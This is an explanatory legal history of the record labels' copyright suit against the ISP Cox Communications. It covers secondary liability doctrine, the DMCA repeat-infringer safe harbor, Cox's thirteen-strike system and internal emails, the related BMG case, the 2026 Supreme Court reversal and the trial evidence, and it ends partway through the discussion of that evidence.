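# Sony Music v. Cox: the $1 billion verdict over subscribers' music piracy and its reversal

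## When is a company liable for its customers' copyright infringement?

In *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications*, more than fifty record companies and music publishers ("the labels") sued Cox, an American internet service provider, for copyright infringement because it kept subscribers online after repeated notices that their accounts had been used to share music illegally. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion in 2019, and an appeals court threw out the award in 2024 but upheld part of the liability finding. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for Cox, sparing it a second trial on damages that Cox had said could cost as much as $1.5 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *US Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026).

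The labels argued that Cox was liable for its customers' infringement, not that it had copied any songs itself. Judges developed most of the law on this kind of liability, and Congress made one important addition in 1998.

### File sharers and their ISPs

Justice Clarence Thomas's main opinion in the US Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) started from direct infringement, in which someone violates a copyright owner's exclusive right to copy, distribute or digitally transmit a work. The direct infringers in this case were people using Cox connections. The labels could have sued them, with damages of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement.

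These people shared music over peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers send files directly to one another without a central server. One common method is BitTorrent, a set of rules for communication between computers. In *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018), an earlier suit against Cox by a music publisher, Judge Diana Gribbon Motz of the Fourth Circuit explained that BitTorrent is fast because a user fetches pieces of a file from several computers at once and can pass each piece on while the rest is still downloading. The ISP carries this traffic but neither stores the files nor supplies the software.

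The record industry first sued companies that supplied peer-to-peer software, starting with Napster in December 1999. It won most of those cases, but users kept moving to new networks. This history comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2008), a digital-rights group that opposed the industry in court. On September 8, 2003, the industry's trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), turned to users and announced suits against 261 people.

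The RIAA's investigators ran the same file-sharing software as everyone else, searched for the labels' recordings and noted the number, called an Internet Protocol (IP) address, that identified each connection offering them. Only the ISP can match an IP address to a customer, so the RIAA needed the ISPs' records. At first it used a provision of the 1998 law that let copyright owners get a subpoena from a court clerk without filing a suit. In December 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that the provision did not cover files on subscribers' own computers. After that the RIAA sued "John Doe" defendants and asked judges to authorize subpoenas for their names.

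Most of the people the RIAA sued settled, usually for between $3,000 and $11,000. EFF was campaigning against the suits and chose examples that supported its case, but some of them show a real weakness in how the RIAA identified defendants. The RIAA sued a Wisconsin man who was not the ISP's customer at the time of the sharing, but whose old cable modem was still listed under his name in the records. It dropped a suit against a mother who said she was the wrong person, then sued her 14-year-old daughter.

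An IP address identifies an account, which many people may use. Thomas gave the examples of a household, a coffee shop and a college dormitory. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not with his reasoning, added a neighbor who has the Wi-Fi password and a small regional ISP that buys its connection from Cox and resells it to thousands of people. A notice to the ISP cannot identify the person who used the connection. The notices that the monitoring firm Rightscorp sent to Cox for BMG, for example, contained the copyright owner's name, the title of the work, the IP address, the time and a sworn statement that the notice was accurate.

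By December 2008 the music industry had sued more than 35,000 people, and it gave up the campaign, as Geist noted in *RIAA Abandoning P2P Lawsuits* (2008). It now wanted ISPs to act against infringing subscribers. Corbin (2008), in *The RIAA's About-Face on Lawsuits*, described a "graduated response", in which the RIAA would email a warning to the ISP, which would forward it to the subscriber. In Geist's summary, a subscriber would lose internet access after three warnings.

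Thomas wrote that suing people one at a time "does little to stem the tide" when so many infringe. It also brings in little money. EFF described a sugar mill worker who earned $21,000 a year and faced more than $500,000 in penalties for her daughter's downloads. She could not afford the $4,000 settlement on offer. An ISP with millions of paying subscribers can pay far more, if the law makes it liable.

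### Contributory and vicarious liability

Unlike the Patent Act, the Copyright Act does not expressly make one party liable for another's infringement. Judges filled this gap with principles from the common law, the rules that courts develop case by case. They created two kinds of liability, together called secondary liability.

Lower courts usually take their tests for contributory and vicarious liability from *Gershwin Publishing Corporation v. Columbia Artists Management, Inc.* (1971), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Columbia Artists managed concert artists and organized local associations to supply them with audiences in towns too small for a commercial promoter. In January 1965 its artists performed "Bess, You Is My Woman Now" at one association's concert without a license. The firm had not performed the song itself, but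 it had set up the association, collected the song titles from the artists, had programs printed and taken a cut of the fees. It had also deliberately made no attempt to clear the rights. The court held it liable on both grounds.

Vicarious liability applies to a company that has the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it, even if the company does not know about the infringement. Contributory liability applies to a company that, "with knowledge of the infringing activity, induces, causes or materially contributes" to it, whether or not the company profits.

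The phrase "materially contributes" can reach a long way. The Second Circuit took its illustration from an earlier case about pirated records, in which the advertising agency that placed the ads, the radio station that broadcast them and the firm that shipped the records could all be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, what the records were. Advertising and shipping are ordinary services, and it was the knowledge that made selling them wrongful. The labels made much the same argument about internet access. (The stakes in 1971 were lower: the publisher received $250 in damages and $125 for its lawyers.)

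### The Betamax case and Grokster

The US Supreme Court first squarely faced the problem of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc* (1984), known as the Betamax case. Universal and Disney had sued Sony, whose music arm would later lead the suit against Cox, for selling the Betamax home video recorder. They sought nothing from the people who owned one. Surveys by both sides found that most owners used the machine mainly for "time-shifting", which meant recording a program, watching it once at a later time and then erasing it.

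Sony won by five votes to four. The case against it rested on its selling the machines when it should have known that some buyers would infringe, and Justice John Paul Stevens found no precedent in copyright law for liability on that basis. He instead borrowed the "staple article" doctrine from patent law, under which a seller is not a contributory infringer merely because buyers misuse a product that also has substantial lawful uses. Without such a rule, patent and copyright owners would gain control over the sale of things their rights do not cover. For the seller to be protected, Stevens wrote, the product need "merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

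Time-shifting met that standard for two reasons. Many copyright owners, including the big sports leagues, did not mind it. Even when the owner objected, recording a broadcast at home to watch later was fair use, a copyright exception, because the studios had not shown that it was likely to harm the market for their programs. Sony's only contact with Betamax users came at the moment of sale, which matters for later cases about ISPs because they serve their customers every day and can cut them off.

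The US Supreme Court returned to the question in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2005), a case about peer-to-peer software. Grokster and a second company, StreamCast, gave their programs away and sold advertising that appeared on users' screens. A statistician working for the copyright owners found that nearly 90% of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted works. The companies disputed that figure but did not dispute that most downloads were infringing. They still won in the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. That court reasoned that the software had lawful uses and that the companies, with no central server, could not know about particular infringements in time to act. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, this was the first time a court had protected peer-to-peer software companies in a music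 piracy case.

The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Justice David Souter's opinion relied heavily on the companies' own words and plans. Both had courted former Napster users. StreamCast had drafted an advertisement calling its program the "#1 alternative to Napster", and its chief technology officer had said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued". Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned more as people used the software more. Souter concluded that a company is liable for inducement when it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement and shows that aim by clear statements or other active steps.

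Souter wrote that knowing customers infringe is not enough for inducement, and neither is failing to take steps against it, if there is no other evidence of intent. But he also wrote that the Betamax decision did not displace the common law's rules on liability for fault, and he left for a later case the question of how much lawful use is "substantial".

Neither decision involved a company like Cox, which did not advertise piracy and sold a service with many lawful uses, but kept many accounts connected after receiving infringement notices about them. Lower courts decided such cases under the material-contribution test from *Gershwin*. In 2026 the Supreme Court rejected that approach and limited contributory liability to inducement and to services "tailored to" infringement, meaning those with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

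### The safe harbor for ISPs

Between those two decisions, Congress addressed ISPs' liability directly in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of October 28, 1998. Under the act's safe harbor, section 512 of Title 17 of the US Code, an ISP that qualifies owes no damages, costs or attorneys' fees for infringing material that merely passes through its network. A court can still order the ISP to close a particular infringer's account.

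A broadband company meets several of the conditions in its normal operations. Someone else must start the transmission, the process must be automatic, and the company must not choose the recipients, change the content or keep copies for longer than the transmission requires. Companies that host their users' files must also remove infringing material when they receive a proper notice. A company that only provides connections has nothing to remove, because the files are on its subscribers' computers. Its main way to stop a persistent infringer is to end that subscriber's service.

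Cox's protection depended on the condition in section 512(i). An ISP must have "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy of terminating "repeat infringers" in "appropriate circumstances", and it must tell subscribers about the policy. The Act defines none of these phrases. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Virginia, where the labels sued, gave "repeat infringer" its ordinary meaning of someone who infringes more than once, whether or not a court has ruled against that person.

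Judge Motz found the purpose of the condition in congressional committee reports. The committees wanted people who repeatedly or flagrantly used their internet access to infringe to face a "realistic threat of losing that access". They did not want ISPs to spy on their customers, and under section 512(m) the safe harbor does not depend on an ISP monitoring its network or looking for infringement. Roughly, an ISP could leave copyright owners to find the infringement as long as it was prepared to disconnect the worst offenders. The Fourth Circuit held in the BMG case that Cox had not met the condition, so Cox faced the labels' suit without the safe harbor.

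Losing the safe harbor did not make Cox liable. Under section 512(l), an ISP's failure to qualify "shall not bear adversely" on its other defenses, including the defense that its conduct was not infringement. The labels therefore still had to prove contributory or vicarious liability. They also argued that Congress was unlikely to have created a safe harbor from liability that did not exist, and the justices split on that argument in 2026.

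### Timeline

- **2018:** The labels sue Cox in federal court in Virginia, alleging both contributory and vicarious liability.
- **2019:** After a twelve-day trial, the jury finds Cox liable on both theories for willful infringement of 10,017 works and awards $1 billion.
- **January 12, 2021:** The trial court enters judgment, having refused to overturn the verdict or reduce the award.
- **February 20, 2024:** The Fourth Circuit rejects vicarious liability, upholds contributory liability and orders a new trial on damages. Cox later reprinted the opinion in its *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, part of its request for Supreme Court review.
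- **2025:** The Supreme Court agrees to hear Cox's appeal on contributory liability and turns down the labels' appeal on vicarious liability. It hears argument on December 1.
- **March 25, 2026:** The US Supreme Court reverses the finding of contributory liability. Seven justices join Thomas's opinion or wrote it; Sotomayor and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agree only that Cox should win.

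## What did Cox do about repeat infringers, and why did it lose the safe harbor?

On paper, Cox had the kind of policy that section 512(i) requires. Its subscribers agreed not to use their connections to infringe copyrights, and Cox reserved the right to suspend or terminate them if they did. It also had an automated system for responding to infringement notices, with termination as the last step. The courts that denied Cox the safe harbor looked at how the system worked in practice, especially how few subscribers Cox permanently disconnected.

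### The thirteen strikes

Cox created its Cox Abuse Tracking System in the early 2000s to handle complaints about customers' use of the network. For copyright complaints, the system counted the notices against each account and responded more strongly as the number rose. The Fourth Circuit set out the steps in its 2018 opinion in BMG's suit:

| Notice | Cox's response |
|---|---|
| 1st | Cox does nothing. |
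| 2nd to 7th | Cox emails the subscriber a warning each time. |
| 8th and 9th | Cox limits the connection to a single page with a warning, until the subscriber clicks to acknowledge it. |
| 10th and 11th | Cox suspends service until the subscriber calls a technician, who explains why, advises removing the infringing files and restores the connection. |
| 12th | Cox suspends service again and sends the subscriber to a specialized technician, who gives another warning and restores the connection. |
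| 13th | Cox suspends service and, for the first time, considers termination. |

Even the thirteenth notice did not end a subscription automatically, and it was harder to reach than the table suggests. Cox counted at most one notice per subscriber per day, so a person who shared dozens of albums in an evening got one strike. It also reset the count every six months. A subscriber therefore had to draw notices on thirteen different days within six months to be considered for termination.

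Cox's system had once been stricter. In Sony Music Entertainment's *Brief for Respondents* (2025), the labels told the Supreme Court that Cox had raised its limit from three strikes to ten, then twelve, then thirteen, and had made termination optional instead of mandatory. Judge Liam O'Grady, who presided over both BMG's trial and the labels', wrote that some of the loosening happened between 2008 and 2010. According to his 2020 opinion, reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, one undisputed motive was to reduce phone calls to Cox's abuse staff.

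In April 2011 Cox cut the number of employees handling abuse complaints at its technical operations center from nine to four, and it rejected several requests for more. The abuse team dealt with phishing, spam and malware as well as copyright. In one message, a team member recalled telling copyright holders to send fewer notices "or give us money to hire people". The labels cited testimony that the software could easily have processed many more complaints. The limit seems to have been staff, since automated emails took almost no staff time but every suspension from the tenth notice on led to a phone call.

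### Caps on notices and suspensions

Cox also limited how many notices it accepted from each sender. The labels' notices came from MarkMonitor, which the RIAA had hired to find infringement on peer-to-peer networks. Cox raised the RIAA's daily limit in stages and eventually held it at 600, although the RIAA had asked for at least 800 or 1,000. Notices over the limit did not count toward a subscriber's thirteen notices.

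Sony Music Entertainment and the other labels said Cox received about 5.8 million notices from all senders over two years and deleted roughly two-thirds of them. They also said Cox dealt with only 22% of the RIAA's notices because of the cap. That percentage is hard to reconcile with the 163,148 notices MarkMonitor sent during the claim period, from February 2013 to November 2014. Those average about 246 a day, well under the cap of 600, so the 22% probably refers to a different count or to a time when the cap was lower.

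Cox had a separate daily limit on suspensions. The labels said the limit was 300 and that Cox usually reached it by nine or ten in the morning. A subscriber whose next strike should have led to a suspension could escape it if too many others had already qualified that day.

### The internal emails

Jason Zabek ran the abuse team, and his emails badly hurt Cox in court. In February 2010 he wrote "F the dmca!!!" to his staff. Another executive, using the name "Paranoid Panda", asked him to "please stop sending out e-mails saying F the law", because the other side could obtain them if anyone sued. Zabek's deputy, Joe Sikes, responded to a rise in notices with "WE NEED TO CAP THESE SUCKERS!" O'Grady said that email referred to the hundreds of complaints a day coming from Fox.

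In another message, an employee expected a subscriber to "likely fail again" but proposed giving him another chance because "he pays 317.63 a month". When an employee pointed out a customer he considered a habitual abuser, Zabek answered, "It is fine. We need the customers." The labels later used such messages as evidence that Cox profited from infringement.

After an employee disconnected a persistent infringer, Zabek wrote in reply that he would have let the customer back on, because infringement did not hurt the network the way spam, hacking and cyberattacks did. Cox's rules were likewise stricter about excessive bandwidth use, which does burden a network, and subscribers faced termination for it after three strikes.

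The emails also don't suggest that Cox held back because it distrusted the notices. Zabek told his team in August 2010 that 99% of the violations came from people using file-sharing software on purpose, not from malware. An internal assessment that the labels cited was a little more cautious. It concluded that subscribers with six notices were most likely infringing, had left their wireless network without a password or had a compromised connection.

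In its *Brief for the Petitioners* (2025), Cox Communications dismissed the messages in BMG's case as "stray messages between a handful of Cox employees". The dates help Cox somewhat, because "F the dmca!!!" came three years before the labels' claim period began. But Zabek and Sikes set the abuse team's policy, and Cox's lawyers promised at the labels' trial to stand "shoulder to shoulder" with them. The emails would also have mattered less if Cox had regularly disconnected repeat infringers, but its own records showed that it had not.

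### Terminations, and Cox's 98% figure

During the claim period, Cox terminated 32 subscribers for violating its Acceptable Use Policy. The Supreme Court, like the labels, described all 32 as terminations for infringement. But the appeals court noted in 2024 that the policy also covers other misconduct, so the number terminated for infringement alone may be lower. Over the same period, Cox disconnected 619,711 subscribers (597,796 residential and 21,915 business) for not paying their bills.

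The labels made much of this contrast. It shows that Cox could disconnect people in large numbers and was willing to leave households without internet access. It is less useful for judging how many infringers Cox should have terminated, because an ISP loses no revenue by disconnecting a customer who has stopped paying. It does lose revenue by disconnecting an infringer with a $300 monthly bill, and the labels' point was this difference in incentives.

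Cox answered that it rarely needed to terminate anyone because its warnings worked. Cox Communications gave the following figures:

- Nearly half of the customers who received a warning email never drew another notice.
- More than three-quarters never got past three warnings.
- 87% stopped after five.
- Once Cox added suspensions, the share rose to 98%.

The Supreme Court repeated this as Cox's claim that its system "ended 98% of identified infringement", but the figure is a share of customers, not of infringement. A household that shared one song and then stopped counts as much as one that shared music for years. An account with no further notices also counts as one where infringement had ended, although MarkMonitor could detect only a fraction of the sharing on these networks. If Cox counted only the notices that its system accepted, a subscriber whose later notices Cox had deleted would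 look like one who had stopped. There is also no comparison group to show how many customers would have stopped without a warning.

Still, the figures deserve some weight, because if most warned subscribers never drew another notice, one or two notices are weak evidence that a person will infringe again. The labels themselves said that notices often stop infringement when an ISP takes them seriously, and their representatives testified that they did not want any subscribers terminated.

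The remaining 2% are harder for Cox to explain. The labels' case involved about 57,000 accounts, roughly 1% of Cox's customers, so the remaining 2% comes to more than 1,100 accounts. Cox said these were the accounts it considered terminating, and it terminated a few dozen.

Cox said it held back from terminating accounts because cutting off a shared connection punishes innocent people. It said that 48 of the 49 accounts with the most notices belonged to regional ISPs, university housing, military barracks, apartment buildings and similar customers. Termination does pose this problem, since a notice identifies only the account. The labels replied that nothing in the trial record showed Cox holding back for that reason. They pointed to a fraternity house that had drawn 67 notices while paying Cox $12,525. All 32 subscribers whom Cox did terminate were residential customers. Concern for people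 in barracks and dormitories also does not explain the emails about individual subscribers' monthly payments.

### BMG and the notices that Cox never read

Cox lost the safe harbor in a separate suit by BMG, before the labels sued. Rightscorp sent BMG's notices, while MarkMonitor sent the labels'. Some accounts confuse the two cases because they had the same defendant, the same trial judge and much of the same evidence.

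Unlike MarkMonitor's notices, Rightscorp's included a settlement offer. The subscriber could pay $20 or $30 for a release from liability for the infringement described in the notice, and Rightscorp asked Cox to pass the offer on. When the first notices arrived in the spring of 2011, Cox refused to process or forward them unless Rightscorp removed the offers. Rightscorp declined and kept sending them in large numbers. That fall Cox "blacklisted" the firm, deleting its notices without opening them.

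BMG hired Rightscorp in December 2011, after Cox had blacklisted the company, so Cox never looked at any notice sent for BMG. Seiver, who had represented a cable trade group that supported Cox in the appeal, put BMG's claim at 1.8 million notices in *Appeals Court Affirmed Cox Not Eligible for DMCA Safe Harbor* (2018). Cox had some reason to object to delivering payment demands to its customers, but the Fourth Circuit observed that it never considered removing the demands itself or telling subscribers in some other way what Rightscorp had seen.

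BMG sued on November 26, 2014, alleging contributory and vicarious liability. In 2015 O'Grady ruled before trial that no reasonable jury could find that Cox qualified for the safe harbor. The appeals court agreed on February 1, 2018, in a unanimous opinion by Judge Motz.

### Terminations that did not last

Much of Motz's reasoning concerned what happened after Cox terminated someone. In a 2009 email, Zabek told his team that they could reactivate a customer terminated for copyright infringement and restart the count of notices. He called this an "unwritten semi-policy". He told another employee that the termination itself had satisfied the safe harbor, so Cox could "start over" and, by reactivating the customer, "collect a few extra weeks of payments". Cox later reactivated every account it terminated for infringement between the start of the period at issue and September 2012.

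In September 2012 Cox stopped its practice of terminating subscribers and then reactivating them, and a new customer service representative received an email saying that "we now terminate, for real". BMG argued that Cox had merely replaced one way of keeping infringers with another, and the termination figures support this. Cox had terminated and reactivated an average of 15.5 subscribers a month before the change, but afterward it terminated fewer than one a month.

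Between September 2012 and the end of October 2014, the total was 21. At least 17 of those subscribers had paid late or used too much bandwidth, which left at most four terminations for infringement. In the same period Cox issued more than 500,000 warning emails and temporary suspensions. (The 21 is lower than the 32 in the labels' case, although the periods largely overlap, so the parties must have counted differently in the two suits.)

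Motz also described subscribers whom Cox's staff regarded as repeat infringers. One was upset at getting caught "after years of doing this", and Cox kept him. Another had received an "absolute last chance" to remove all file-sharing software. After the next complaint, a manager ordered one more suspension instead of termination, noting that the customer paid over $400 a month and that every termination meant lost revenue.

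Cox's main legal defense was that only people whom a court has found liable count as "repeat infringers," a reading Motz rejected. Cox pointed out that other parts of the Act refer to "alleged" infringers, and argued that "infringer" alone must therefore mean something more. Motz agreed that it meant more than someone accused of infringement, but another provision of the Act treats actual infringement as distinct from both claimed infringement and infringement that someone has "ultimately determined" to have occurred. Cox's system would not have met the condition even on Cox's reading, because it counted complaints and ignored court judgments.

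Cox also argued that it lacked actual knowledge of its subscribers' infringement. Motz answered that Cox had reactivated everyone regardless of what it knew about them, and that it had the burden of proving its own defense. Cox also could not excuse four bad cases as occasional lapses when it had made at most four real terminations. Finally, Cox relied on the statute's phrase "appropriate circumstances", which seems to leave an ISP some discretion. Motz accepted that ISPs need flexibility and that it is hard to decide when to cut off someone's internet access. But Cox could not point to any criteria its employees had used to decide when termination was appropriate, and the evidence showed that they based their decisions on revenue.

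A commentator for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2018) found "no big surprise" in this part of the decision, given Cox's record. Cox still objected in 2025 that the court had used a few outlying customers to strip it of protection for every infringement on every account. An ISP that hasn't reasonably implemented a repeat infringer policy does lose the safe harbor entirely, which is harsh if it handles most complaints well and fails with only a few persistent offenders. But the court based its ruling on Cox's years of automatic reactivation, followed by two years with almost no terminations, rather than on a few customers.

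Motz held that an ISP must at least enforce its own policy in some meaningful way, which Cox had not done. She did not hold that thirteen strikes were too many, so the decision also left other ISPs with little idea of how many are reasonable.

### The $25 million verdict and the retrial

Without the safe harbor, Cox went to trial on BMG's claims in 2015. After two weeks, the jury found Cox liable for willful contributory infringement but not for vicarious infringement. It awarded BMG $25 million, or about $17,900 for each of 1,397 copyrights. O'Grady added more than $8 million for BMG's legal fees.

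The Fourth Circuit set all of this aside because of the jury instruction on knowledge. O'Grady had told the jurors that they could hold Cox liable if it "knew or should have known" that users of its service were infringing BMG's works, and had induced, caused or materially contributed to the infringement. Motz found two mistakes in the instruction.

"Should have known" is a negligence standard. It would make an ISP liable for infringement it carelessly failed to notice, whereas in *Grokster* the Supreme Court had described contributory infringement as *intentionally* inducing or encouraging infringement. Cox had not urged anyone to share music, so Motz had to explain how an ISP could intend infringement. She relied on a rule from tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that a person who acts knowing a result is substantially certain to follow counts as having intended that result.

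Her example was a company that rents out video recorders. If it learns that a particular customer is using one to infringe and renews the lease anyway, a court may presume that it intends the infringement that follows. She found support in *Henry v. A.B. Dick Co.*, a 1912 patent case in which the Supreme Court upheld a seller's liability for selling ink to a specific buyer it expected to use the ink to infringe. Ink has many lawful uses, but the seller was liable because of what it knew about that buyer.

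Motz accepted "willful blindness", in which a company deliberately avoids confirming what it strongly suspects, as the only substitute for actual knowledge. The Supreme Court had accepted willful blindness but not recklessness or negligence in a 2011 patent case, and Motz applied the same standard to copyright.

The second mistake in the instruction was that it did not say *whose* infringement Cox had to know about. If Cox had data showing that some of its subscribers shared BMG's songs, but not which ones, a jury could have found that this was enough under O'Grady's wording. Motz held that it was not, because an ISP with only general knowledge cannot tell that any given customer will infringe. The ISP must know enough about specific infringements to do something about them.

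Under the resulting standard, Cox was contributorily liable only if it knew that infringement was "substantially certain" to result from continuing to serve particular subscribers, or was willfully blind to specific instances of infringement. This protects ISPs better than a "should have known" standard, but it is hard to apply because knowledge that a subscriber will infringe again has to be inferred from notices of past infringement. Motz did not say how many notices would be enough. Cox raised this problem in the labels' case, but too late.

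She rejected Cox's broader argument that the Betamax case protected it because internet access has substantial lawful uses. She read the case as not protecting a company that kept supplying customers it knew were infringing. The Supreme Court rejected that view in 2026.

BMG argued that the verdict should stand because the jury had found Cox's infringement willful. That finding was not enough, because O'Grady's instructions allowed the jury to base it on recklessness, a lower standard than willful blindness. Cox asked the court to rule in its favor outright. Motz refused because BMG had "powerful evidence" that Cox had blinded itself by arranging never to receive more than a million notices, so a properly instructed jury would have to decide.

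BMG and Cox settled in August 2018, on the eve of the retrial, so no second jury decided the case. The labels had filed their own suit on July 31. Their claim period, which ended on November 26, 2014, the day BMG sued, fell within the time for which Cox had already lost the safe harbor. BMG had relied mainly on willful blindness because Cox had deleted Rightscorp's notices unread. The labels were better placed to argue that Cox actually knew of the infringement, because MarkMonitor's notices had gone into Cox's system and Cox had sent warnings to subscribers in response.

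## What did the labels prove at trial?

Sixteen record companies and thirty-seven music publishers took Cox to trial. They belonged to the Sony, Universal and Warner groups, each of which had both record companies and publishers in the case. A song file usually contains two copyrighted works, the musical composition and the recording of it. The publishers sued over the compositions and the record companies over the recordings.

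The labels filed their complaint in federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, on July 31, 2018. For most of the labels, the claim period ran from February 1, 2013, to November 26, 2014. Copyright owners normally have three years to sue, so these claims would have been too late if Cox had not signed agreements suspending the deadline.

In their complaint, included in the *Joint Appendix Volume 1 of 2* (2025), the labels said their notices had identified almost 20,000 repeat infringers. Their most extreme example was an internet address that drew 142 notices on at least 116 different days over a 601-day period. Even with Cox's daily limit and six-month resets, this subscriber would have averaged about 35 strikes every six months, nearly three times the number at which Cox considered termination. But Cox said nearly all of its most-reported accounts were shared connections, so this address may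 have been one too.

The labels had to prove that they owned the copyrights, that Cox's subscribers had infringed them, and that Cox was contributorily or vicariously liable. Before the trial, Judge O'Grady decided who owned the copyrights and whether Cox had the knowledge required for contributory liability, and he left the rest to the jury.

### How MarkMonitor built a notice

MarkMonitor looked for the labels' music on four peer-to-peer networks: BitTorrent, Gnutella, eDonkey and Ares. More than 90% of the notices in the case concerned BitTorrent. O'Grady described the procedure in his June 2020 opinion, which is in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*:

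1. The first time MarkMonitor came across a file, it downloaded the whole file.
2. Another company, Audible Magic, compared the sound with a database of known recordings, a technique called audio fingerprinting. A match supplied the artist, album and track.
3. MarkMonitor stored these details with the file's hash value, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so MarkMonitor could recognize other copies without downloading them.
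4. When MarkMonitor found a Cox subscriber with a matching file, its software connected to the subscriber's computer. This "handshake" confirmed that the computer was online, running a file-sharing program and downloading or distributing the file. The subscriber's program also reported what percentage of the file it had.
5. MarkMonitor sent Cox a notice giving the IP address, the date and time, the hash and the network.

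The labels' technical expert, Frederiksen-Cross, put the chance of two different files sharing a hash at about one in a trillion trillion. Cox disputed that hashes were reliable evidence, but O'Grady found nothing in the trial record to support its doubts.

The method therefore provided good evidence that someone on a Cox connection had a copy of a particular song and was running software that offered it to others, but weaker evidence of what that person had done with the song. MarkMonitor could observe a subscriber's exchanges only with its own software, so it had no direct evidence that the subscriber had shared a file with anyone else. It also did not download the song from each subscriber it reported, and it usually could not tell where the subscriber got the copy. Cox based much of its defense on these gaps in the evidence.

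### The rulings before trial

Both sides asked for summary judgment, in which a judge decides an issue without a jury because the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. Judge O'Grady ruled in November 2019 and issued an amended opinion on November 27, shortly before the trial.

To prove ownership, the labels submitted 15,313 computer files of registrations, contracts and other records. Cox objected that 1,209 works lacked documents tracing ownership through mergers, acquisitions and name changes, and that the labels had improperly registered 238 recordings as "works made for hire". O'Grady rejected these objections because Cox had produced no evidence that the labels' claims of ownership were wrong, but he excluded 78 works that the labels had registered too late to claim statutory damages.

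His ruling on knowledge helped the labels much more. He held as a matter of law that MarkMonitor's notices had given Cox the knowledge that the BMG decision required, because they identified specific infringements that Cox "could *do* something about". He contrasted them with the notices in a Ninth Circuit case, where copyright owners had sent phone companies 150-page lists of titles without saying who had infringed which ones, or when. Cox could look up the subscriber behind each of MarkMonitor's notices and suspend the account. It had also set up a special email address for such notices, and O'Grady thought it would be "farcical" to argue that Cox did not know about them.

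Cox objected that each notice named only one song. The hash might refer to a file containing others, but Cox could not tell that from reading the notice. O'Grady answered that Cox had to know about the act of infringement, meaning the downloading or distribution of a file, not about every work in the file. One notice could therefore establish that Cox knew of the infringement of both a recording and the composition it contained. This mattered especially to the publishers, because MarkMonitor was working for the record companies' trade association. According to O'Grady, more than 3,000 of the works in the suit involved such an overlap.

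Cox also tried to exclude its business customers, whose connections might serve many people. It relied on *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales*, in which a film's owners had traced infringement to the internet connection of an adult foster care home in Oregon. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the home's owner responsible merely because the account was in his name. O'Grady distinguished the case because the defendant there was an account holder and Cox was an ISP. He wrote that Cox could identify the customer and respond whether an address belonged to a home or a business.

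That answer is fair on whether Cox could have acted, since Cox could have asked a hotel to deal with its guests' file sharing. It is less convincing on what Cox knew about the infringer. If Cox receives ten notices about a hotel, ten guests may each have infringed once, and all of them may have left. The rule that Cox must know about "particular subscribers" treats the hotel as a single repeat infringer.

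O'Grady also did not ask whether Cox knew that the same subscribers would infringe *again*, although the Fourth Circuit's test seemed to require that knowledge. Cox hadn't raised the point, so it couldn't argue it later on appeal. The jury still had to decide whether the infringements had occurred, but Cox could no longer deny knowing about any that had.

### Did the subscribers share the songs?

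The twelve-day trial took place in December 2019. The labels limited their case to subscribers with at least three notices against them, which excluded people with a single stray notice. But that limit was far below Cox's own threshold for termination. Judging by Cox's figures on its warnings, the case probably still included many people who soon stopped pirating music.

The jury considered 10,017 copyrighted works. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021), 6,734 were sound recordings; the rest were compositions. Damages depended on how many works subscribers had infringed, not how often, so the labels did not have to prove every download. For each work, they had to show that subscribers had violated at least one of two exclusive rights, distribution or reproduction.

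Cox argued that the labels hadn't proved distribution, only that songs were available for sharing. A 1997 Fourth Circuit case gave the labels a possible answer. The court had held that a church distributed a work by making an unauthorized microfiche copy available to the public in its libraries, even without proof that anyone had borrowed it. But O'Grady read that case as applying only when actual distribution is impossible to prove. Here the labels could prove some distribution, even if only for a fraction of the sharing, so they needed evidence that subscribers had done more than offer songs.

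The labels' evidence was largely circumstantial. Frederiksen-Cross explained that all four networks use a "tit-for-tat" system that gives priority to users who upload as well as download. Cox's own expert agreed that BitTorrent users generally supply pieces of a file as well as retrieve them. A subscriber who had a song on one of these networks had therefore likely sent at least parts of it to other people.

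The labels also relied on William Lehr, an economist, who cited a study of what people share on BitTorrent. By his account, only 0.55% of the content was non-infringing and potentially legitimate. He also said the researchers had examined 12,500 torrents (files or sets of files shared over BitTorrent) and found only two that offered non-infringing content. These figures can't measure quite the same thing, because two in 12,500 is less than 0.02%, but by either one nearly all of the content was infringing. O'Grady noted that the study did not cover the other three networks.

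The study helped show that people used BitTorrent mainly to obtain and pass on pirated copies. It was hardly needed to show that the files in this case contained the labels' music, since MarkMonitor had identified them by fingerprint and hash. Cox's own abuse team also thought BitTorrent was used mainly for piracy. Zabek, its head, had written in an email that BitTorrent "is used for one thing only", and O'Grady noted that the team had not suggested the notices were wrong.

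### Did they download them?

Cox argued that the labels had not proved illegal reproduction, because subscribers might have bought the songs lawfully from iTunes or Amazon before putting them on a file-sharing network.

For about 15% of the subscribers, the labels had direct evidence against this explanation. MarkMonitor's records showed these subscribers with part of a file at first and all of it later, so they had downloaded the rest in between. Frederiksen-Cross testified that for these users it was "a fact that they were downloading copies".

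For the other 85%, the jury had to infer where the songs came from. Frederiksen-Cross compared the networks to a bar, saying that a man standing in one with a beer in his hand probably bought it there. Cox replied that if some of the drinkers had obtained their beer unlawfully, the labels had to prove which ones. O'Grady sided with the labels and thought it implausible that people were buying songs to give them away on networks that already carried so much pirated music.

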